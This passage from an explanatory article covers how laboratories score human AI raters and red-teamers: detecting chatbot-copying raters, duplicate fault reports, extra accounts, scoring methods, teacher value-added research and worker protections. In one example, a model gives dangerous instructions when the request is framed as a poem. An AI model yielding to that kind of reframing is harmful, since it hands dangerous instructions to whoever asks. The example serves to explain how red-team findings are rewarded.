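| H pastes chatbot labels, J honest | 82% | 75.9% | 6.1 | 0 |
| Both paste chatbot labels | 100% | 75.9% | 24.1 | 0 |

The third row shows that H can earn as much as an honest rater by using only a chatbot. The correction removes that pay too. This is reasonable for the laboratory, since H's labels add nothing to the AI labels it already has.

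### Does the correction work?

Chatbots don't give identical answers every time, so Zhang and colleagues checked how much agreement the AI labels could explain. They used five language models, including GPT-4, to label social media comments and pairs of AI answers. Even when the copied labels and the laboratory's labels came from the same model, some unexplained agreement usually remained. But people agreed with one another more than this, so honest work would still score higher. When the labels came from different models, the laboratory's labels often explained much less of the agreement. If the laboratory doesn't know which chatbot people use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely model and keeping the lowest.

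They then replaced some of the real raters in the datasets with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, others answered at random, and a third group gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the pool. The researchers measured detection by AUC, as in the tests of influence functions. On 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, the results were:

| Method | Average AUC | AUC exceeded in 90% of trials |
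|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Simple peer prediction | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Agreement that differs from the AI's label | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Peer prediction with AI correction | 0.85 | 0.77 |

An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so in some pools the other methods ranked honest people as more suspicious than cheats. Copiers misled a label-aggregation model in a similar way in the earlier example. On three tasks about hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the correction improved on simple peer prediction by only 0.01 to 0.02. So far, then, it has helped mainly on preference data, which laboratories need to train reward models.

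In all but one of the cases tested, the method beat simple peer prediction with AI labels for only half the items. The Dawid-Skene model also works well when few people cheat or when each cheat uses a different chatbot, because there is then no large group of cheats giving similar answers.

An AUC of 0.85 still means a real rater scores worse than a cheat in 15% of comparisons. Some of those real raters may have cheated too, since Zhang and colleagues had to treat everyone in the original data as honest. The score is therefore more useful for choosing whom to investigate than for setting pay or dismissing people.

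The tests also leave out more careful cheating. Someone could read each item and combine their own view with a chatbot's, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such blends can score higher than honest answers. The five models they tested are far weaker than current ones. If an AI model is much more accurate than people, the agreement that remains after the correction may come mostly from people's shared mistakes, and the method would then reward those mistakes.

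### Splitting one fault into several reports

Red-teamers can inflate their scores without copying anyone. Suppose a laboratory pays $50 per fault, and a red-teamer finds that a model gives dangerous instructions when the request is written as a poem. Filing separate reports for a sonnet, a limerick and a haiku would earn $150 instead of $50. Shapley values have the same weakness if the laboratory counts the reports as different faults. If a colleague has found only the sonnet version, the red-teamer shares credit for that report and gets full credit for the other two, which raises the red-teamer's value from 0.5 to 2.5. Like unmerged duplicates, the extra reports also inflate estimates of how many faults remain.

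Honest red-teamers may file the same three reports because they can't tell whether the prompts exploit one weakness or three. Only the developers can test this, by patching the model against the sonnet version and retrying the other two. A laboratory could hold back part of the payment until that test is done, and pay once if a single fix stops all three. This works best for narrow fixes, because a large round of retraining may remove several unrelated faults at once.

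### Opening extra accounts

A laboratory can't assume that each account belongs to a different person, because people can buy extra accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for the online work platforms Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. According to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider alerted it.

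Shapley values reward people for having more accounts. In the earlier red-team example, P and Q both find the same three faults, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. Now P opens a second account and files the same reports again. Three accounts have found each fault, so each account gets a value of 1. P's total rises to 2 and Q's falls to 1, although nobody has found anything new. With *k* accounts, P's total is

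3 × *k* / (*k* + 1)

With five accounts, P would get 2.5 of the 3 available and Q would get 0.5. If R found a fourth fault and the laboratory divides a $400 bonus among P, Q and R, P's second account raises P's share from $150 to $200 and cuts Q's from $150 to $100. R still gets $100, so P's gain comes entirely from Q.

Some other payment rules do not reward extra accounts. If the first finder takes all the credit, reporting the same fault from a second account earns nothing. Leave-one-out values discourage it, because if R reported the fourth fault from two accounts, each account's value would be zero. However, a fixed fee for independent duplicates would reward extra accounts. At $10 per duplicate, P could collect $30 by reporting the three faults again from a second account. A laboratory that pays such a fee should first confirm that the reports come from different people.

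Extra accounts can also defeat peer prediction. Suppose one person runs several accounts that mark the longest 14% of comments as toxic, regardless of content. If length is unrelated to toxicity, these accounts score 24.1 points when paired with one another, even after the AI correction, because the AI labels don't account for their agreement. They score zero when paired with honest raters. If the laboratory pairs accounts at random, the owner would need about 19% of the pool to average more than the 4.5 points that honest raters earn. A smaller share might still be worthwhile, since labeling by length takes almost no effort.

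The reports alone can't distinguish P's second account from Q, who is honest and has found the same faults. Payment details and identity checks are better evidence. A shared internet connection is weaker evidence, since two members of a family may both do this work. Someone who buys an account inherits the previous owner's record. If an account's accuracy on gold items suddenly drops from 90% to 60%, the laboratory should check who is using it before averaging the old and new scores.

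## Choosing a method, checking the scores and acting on them

The scoring methods answer different questions, and a method that divides a bonus sensibly may be a bad guide to whom to dismiss. A laboratory should therefore start from the decision it has to make:

| Method | Question it answers | Data needed | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-aggregation model | How reliable is this rater? | Several labels per item | Overlapping labels | Copiers look accurate |
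| Leave-one-out value | What do we lose if this person leaves? | Separate labels and expert-checked items | A recount, or many training runs | Two people who do the same work both look useless |
| Shapley value | How should we share the credit? | Results for many smaller pools | Many recounts or training runs | Copies and extra accounts earn credit |
| Influence function | Which labels should we recheck? | A trained model and a clean validation set | Hours of computing | Scores change with the training run |
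| Adjusted plus-minus | Who helps when only the team's result is visible? | Audited results from varied teams | Months of shifts | Regular partners are hard to tell apart |
| Value above replacement | Is this person better than the next one? | Results for likely replacements | Testing recruits or AI judges | The baseline is wrong or out of date |
| Unique finds | What did this person find that others missed? | Confirmed faults with duplicates grouped | Staff time | One fault counts as several |

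If people label items separately and experts have checked a few hundred of them, leave-one-out values are a good first choice. They take little computation, and they measure the effect of removing one person, which the laboratory could actually do.

### Four raters, several rankings

Suppose a panel has four raters. A is right 80% of the time, and A2 copies A. B and C work independently and are right 80% and 60% of the time, respectively. The laboratory takes a majority vote and breaks ties by flipping a coin.

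A and A2 always vote together, so B and C can at most force a tie, and only when both disagree with A. When A is right, B and C are both wrong 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time, and the coin goes the wrong way in half of those cases. When A is wrong, B and C are both right 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, and the coin goes the right way in half of those. The panel's accuracy is therefore

0.8 × (1 − 0.04) + 0.2 × 0.24 = 81.6%

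The laboratory can recount the votes without each person:

| Who leaves | What happens | Panel accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or A2 | Three independent raters remain | 83.2% | +1.6 points |
| B | A and A2 decide every item | 80% | −1.6 points |
| C | A and A2 decide every item | 80% | −1.6 points |
| A and A2 | B and C are both right on 48% of items and split on 44% | 70% | −11.6 points |

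A leave-one-out value is the opposite of the change, so it is −1.6 points for A and A2 and +1.6 for B and C. Other methods rank the same four people differently. In the last column, the replacement is an independent recruit who is right 70% of the time:

| Rater | Average agreement with the others | Accuracy estimated by an aggregation model | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value | Value above replacement |
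|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 100% | −1.6 | 9.9 | −0.2 |
| A2 | 75% | 100% | −1.6 | 9.9 | −0.2 |
| B | 64% | 68% | +1.6 | 10.9 | +2.2 |
| C | 56% | 56% | +1.6 | 0.9 | −1.6 |

Agreement and the aggregation model, which assumes independent errors, both rank the copier first. C is worth keeping if the position would otherwise stay empty, but not if the recruit is available. Only B scores well on both leave-one-out value and value above replacement.

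A manager who dismissed everyone with a negative leave-one-out value would lose both A and A2, and accuracy would fall to 70%. Removing one person at a time and recomputing the values avoids this. After A2 leaves, A's value rises from −1.6 to +13.2 points, B's is also +13.2, and C's is +3.2. These values are all positive, so nobody else should leave unless a better replacement is available.

The voting rule also contributes to the negative values. If a four-person panel votes 3–1, removing any one person leaves the same verdict. If it ties, removing a random person is equally likely to tip the vote either way. The panel's accuracy therefore equals the average accuracy of its four possible three-person panels, and the leave-one-out values add up to zero. Unless all four values are zero, at least one rater gets a negative value, however good the raters are. A laboratory can avoid this by comparing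 panels with odd numbers of people or by weighting the votes.

Recounting old votes also can't show which of A and A2 to keep, because their labels are identical. If A leaves, A2 has nobody to copy and may be much less accurate. The laboratory should check who submitted first and have both label some new items separately.

### Checking the scores

The simplest check is whether a person gets similar scores on two halves of their work. Suppose raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 80%, and each rater answers 100 gold items. The shrinkage weight ω is then 25 / (25 + 16) = 61%. This is also the score's *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between raters.

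A laboratory can't see true accuracies, but it can split each person's items at random into two sets of 50 and correlate the two sets of scores. In this example the correlation would be about 0.44. The Spearman-Brown formula converts a correlation *r* between halves into the reliability of the full score:

2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 0.88 / 1.44 = 61%

A reliable score can still be wrong, because A2 would score the same on both halves, as would someone who always got easy items. A second check is whether scores predict later work, preferably on a different mix of items. If one rater's shrunken score is 4 points higher than another's, the first rater should do about 4 points better on average in the next period. If the later gap is usually only 2 points, the laboratory is shrinking its scores too little or measuring something that doesn't last.

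The strongest check is a randomized trial. The laboratory divides its raters at random into two groups, then replaces the lowest-scoring tenth of one group and a random tenth of the other. Both groups have the same turnover, so a lasting difference in panel accuracy would come from using the scores.

This trial would need about 54,000 checked labels per group for an 80% chance of detecting the expected gain. With the figures above, the lowest-scoring tenth would truly be about 6.9 points less accurate than average, so replacing them instead of random people would raise the group's average individual accuracy by only 0.69 points. A first step that needs fewer labels is to keep everyone on for a while and check new labels only from the people selected for replacement, whether by score or at random. The low scorers should be the full 6.9 points less accurate than the randomly selected people,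 and detecting that gap takes about 540 labels per group, or somewhat more to allow for differences between the people selected. This tests whether the scores identify less accurate people, but only the full trial tests whether replacing them improves the panels.

### What research on teachers found

Nobody seems to have run such a trial on AI raters. The best-studied precedent is the *value-added score* for schoolteachers, which compares the test results of a teacher's students with those of similar students elsewhere. Many US states passed laws between 2010 and 2015 requiring teacher evaluations to include objective measures of student performance, such as test scores (Education Week, 2017). The statistical problems are much like those a laboratory faces when it scores raters. Schools don't assign students at random, test scores are noisy, and many things besides the teacher affect them.

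*Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) tested whether such scores measure the teachers themselves. The researchers rated teachers in six school districts using value-added scores, videos of lessons and student surveys from 2009–10. The following year, they randomly assigned whole classes among teachers of the same grade and subject in the same school.

The share of students who stayed with their assigned teacher ranged from 27% in Memphis to 66% in Dallas. To correct for the students who didn't stay, Kane and colleagues divided the effect of the assignment on test scores by its effect on the rating of the teacher students actually had. Suppose assigning students a teacher rated 10 points higher gives them an actual teacher rated only 2.9 points higher on average, and raises their test scores by 2.8 points. Having an actual teacher rated one point higher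 then raises scores by 2.8 / 2.9, or about 0.97 points. A laboratory could make the same correction if raters swap shifts or skip items after random assignment.

If the ratings were right on average, the ratio would be 1. Kane and colleagues estimated it at 0.955, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.714 to 1.196. The ratings therefore predicted average differences between groups of teachers well, but they were much less dependable for individuals. Some teachers in the lowest-rated tenth achieved larger gains than teachers with higher ratings. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) reports that in randomized studies, the correlation between a teacher's earlier score and later students' gains was generally below 0.5.

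Scores also depended on which outcome was measured. When a teacher's predicted effect on state tests was one unit higher, students gained only 0.7 units on tests of conceptual understanding and written answers. *Teacher Effects on Complex Cognitive Skills and Social-Emotional Competencies* (Kraft, 2019) used the same random assignments and found only weak relationships between value-added scores and teachers' effects on complex open-ended tasks, effort and perseverance.

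### The dispute over bias

Random assignment is rare in schools, so other researchers studied what happens when teachers move. If a highly rated teacher joins a grade, the average score in that grade should rise by the amount the rating predicts. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, tested this with records of more than one million children and found little bias. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates*, reached the same conclusion in Los Angeles, even for teachers who moved between schools with very different average scores.

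Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced the main result in North Carolina but found that it failed an additional test. A new teacher can't affect how well students did the year before, so changes in staff should not predict students' earlier scores. But when the average teacher rating rose by one unit, those earlier scores were 0.144 units higher, which means that better-rated teachers had arrived along with better-prepared students.

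After adjusting for this, Rothstein estimated that actual effects were around 0.85 times the predicted ones, so a predicted gap of 10 points between teachers would really be about 8.5. The error is modest on average but falls mostly on teachers with unusual classes, and Rothstein estimates that it would cause about 25% of teachers to be misclassified even in a best case.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff defended their conclusion in a published reply. According to Rothstein, they confirmed the link with earlier scores in their own data but suggested that it arose mechanically, because the same test scores go into the ratings. Rothstein answers that the link also appears with predictions based only on students' demographic characteristics, which is a strong reply. The two sides did not reach agreement, but both sets of estimates imply that the ratings contain real information about teachers, and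 they differ mainly over how much bias the ratings also contain.

Laboratories can avoid much of this dispute by assigning items at random, which is far easier than assigning children at random. They can also borrow Rothstein's test. An AI judge's accuracy on a rater's items doesn't depend on the rater, so if the highest-scoring raters also tend to have items that the AI judge gets right, they have probably been getting easier items. For a reviewer, the equivalent is the accuracy of the labels before review.

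The results of checks made before scores affect anyone's job may not hold afterwards. The American Statistical Association notes that the randomized studies of teachers' scores took place where the scores had low stakes, and that teachers may respond to higher stakes by teaching to the test. A laboratory should therefore repeat its checks after it starts using scores to decide pay or dismissal.

### Why extreme scores drift back

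The person at the top or bottom of a ranking usually got there partly by luck, and the luck won't last. Kane and colleagues measured how much of a teacher's score carried over from one year to another:

| Teachers | Share of the score that carried over |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, grades 6–8 | 51% |
| Mathematics, grades 4–5 | 40% |
| English, grades 4–5 | 35% |
| English, grades 6–8 | 12% |

A mathematics teacher in grades 4–5 who scores 10 points above average should therefore expect to score about 4 points above average in another year. For an English teacher in grades 6–8, the figure is about 1 point.

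This drift can make useless training look effective. Suppose a rater scores 69% on 100 gold items, in a pool where the average is 80% and true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. On the next 100 items, that rater will score about 73.5% on average without any help. If the laboratory retrains the rater in between, it may credit the training with a 4.5-point gain that would have happened anyway. It may also conclude that bonuses make people lazy, because top scorers tend to do worse after receiving one.

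To measure the effect of training, a laboratory can retrain a random half of its low scorers first and the other half a month later. Scores in both halves will drift back toward the average, so any difference between the halves during that month comes from the training.

### How sure to be before acting

The certainty that a decision needs depends on the cost of getting it wrong. If acting on a correct score gains *g* and acting on a mistaken one costs *c*, a laboratory should act when the probability that the score is right exceeds

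*c* / (*c* + *g*)

Suppose retraining gains $150 if the rater needs it and wastes $50 if not. Retraining is then worthwhile when the probability that the rater needs it is above 25%. The rater who scored 69% has about a 66% chance of a true accuracy below 75%, so if the laboratory's standard is to retrain raters below 75%, it should retrain this one.

Dismissal, however, depends on how the rater compares with a replacement. If the next recruit would be right 70% of the time, replacing this rater improves the laboratory's accuracy only if the rater's true accuracy is below 70%. The chance of that is about 13%, even though the rater's measured score is 69%. By contrast, a rater who scored 60% on 400 gold items would have a more than 99% chance of being less accurate than the recruit.

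The threshold for dismissal also depends on whether the laboratory counts the worker's loss. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025. Their median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. At those medians, a worker who lost three months' work would lose about $5,700. If the laboratory counts that loss and gains $300 from a correct dismissal, it should be about 95% sure that a dismissal is correct before going ahead. If it counts only the $300 it would spend on hiring after a wrong dismissal, the threshold falls to 50%.

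| Action | Cost of a mistake | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the person's labels | Small and easy to reverse | A shrunken estimate |
| Retrain | A few hours' pay | A reasonable chance of a real problem |
| Reroute to other items | Moderate, if the person is worse at the new work | A clear difference between kinds of item |
| Change pay | Lost income | Steady results over several periods |
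| Dismiss | Lost livelihood, and perhaps a good rater | Near certainty, new data and a human review |

Reweighting needs no cut-off, because an uncertain score changes a rater's weight less. Rerouting needs more data than an overall score does, because it depends on the difference between a rater's scores on different kinds of item. If a rater answers 50 gold items of each of two kinds and gets about 80% right, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 8 percentage points, twice that of the overall score.

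A sharp cut-off for pay weakens the incentive to be careful and also turns a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in income. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how Houston divided each teacher's value-added score by its standard error and sorted the results into five categories. A teacher at −2.01 was rated "well below" standard and one at −1.99 only "below", although the two scores were practically the same.

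Before dismissing anyone, a laboratory should test the person again on new items. Bad luck probably contributed to the first score, since the laboratory chose the person because that score was low. The second score will not have this selection bias.

Changing the work is often better than changing who does it. The American Statistical Association reports that most studies attribute only 1% to 14% of the variation in students' test scores to teachers, and that most opportunities for improvement lie in the wider system. The figure for raters could be quite different, but instructions are an obvious first thing to check. One AI fact checker in the survey of data workers guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. If many raters fail the same items, rewriting the instructions is likely to help more than dismissing the lowest scorers.

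### What data workers report

Many data workers don't know how their employer scores them. In the survey, only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, 50% said they were somewhat unclear, and 36% said they were very unclear. The union and its partner recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so the sample may overrepresent people with complaints.

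About 31% had been suspended at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described getting a notice for violating community guidelines and then an apparently automated reply from support. Three months later, a manager the worker happened to know got the account restored. The worker concluded that an automated flag was the only reason for the suspension. Another worker described a colleague who lost access to nearly $1,000 in earnings and regained the account two years later.

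Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said the company tries to stop scammers by limiting what it reveals. But she objected that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people", because honest workers also lose their income without learning why.

Working conditions can also make a score misleading. More than half of workers with target times for tasks said the targets were often too short for accurate work. One described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. About 46% of all respondents said that, several times a week or more, they got tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. A low score in these conditions may be a poor guide to how good someone's judgment would be with enough time and training.

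### Notice and appeal

Houston's schools show what can go wrong when nobody can check a score. The software company that calculated the scores kept its methods secret from the teachers and the district. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but did not check the scores. It also said that correcting one teacher's information would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

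The court ruled in 2017 that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct. It rejected their other claims, including that the scores were too irrational to use at all. Rothstein, testifying for the teachers, had agreed that good evidence linked the scores to teachers' effects on test results. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they couldn't independently test or challenge. The ruling rests on constitutional limits on public employers, so it wouldn't directly bind a private laboratory.

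Leave-one-out values, Shapley values and adjusted plus-minus all have the weakness that they depend on everyone else's data. In the four-rater panel, A's value changes by almost 15 points when A2 leaves, although A's own work stays the same. A's accuracy on gold items wouldn't change, and A could check it by seeing the items and the trusted answers. A laboratory should therefore base a dismissal for poor work mainly on evidence that the person can examine, even if a more complicated score first drew attention to them. It would have to retire any gold items it disclosed, but that does much less harm than a wrongful dismissal.

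New European rules require some of these protections. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers platforms that organize paid work in the EU and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It applies wherever the platform is based, and most of its rules on automated management also protect people without an employment contract. Many rating platforms would probably qualify. They must:

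- tell workers by their first working day which main factors affect automated decisions, how much each one matters, and what can lead to suspension;
- have a human being take any decision to suspend or dismiss someone;
- give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect;
- answer a request for review within two weeks, and correct the decision or pay compensation if it violated the worker's rights.

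Workers can also take the ratings they have received to another platform, which could help people whose projects end after a few days. Some of the rules limit how a laboratory can investigate its raters. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, which could prevent a laboratory from automatically monitoring whether stress is affecting the ratings someone gives. They also may not use automated systems to identify people by comparing their biometric data with a database.

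All but four EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to put the directive into national law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, 2026). In June 2026, the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a wider treaty on platform work, which governments still have to ratify. It covers online work such as data labelling (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). In the United States, some workers get similar protections through their unions. In a survey by Equitable Growth (2026), about 38% of union members said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. Requirements to notify workers were the most common, and rights to see the collected data were the least common.

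A laboratory doesn't have to wait for these laws. It can tell raters what it measures, how many items a score uses and what happens at each score level, without revealing which items are gold. When someone appeals, a reviewer who doesn't know the original score can recheck a sample of the disputed labels. If the laboratory asks a rater suspected of cheating to label new items under supervision, it should pay for the rater's time.

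The laboratory should also record how often appeals succeed. If 30 of 100 dismissed raters appeal and 12 win, at least 12% of the dismissals were mistakes. The true share could be much higher, since people may not appeal if they think nobody will listen. Rechecking a random sample of the 70 cases without an appeal would give a better estimate.
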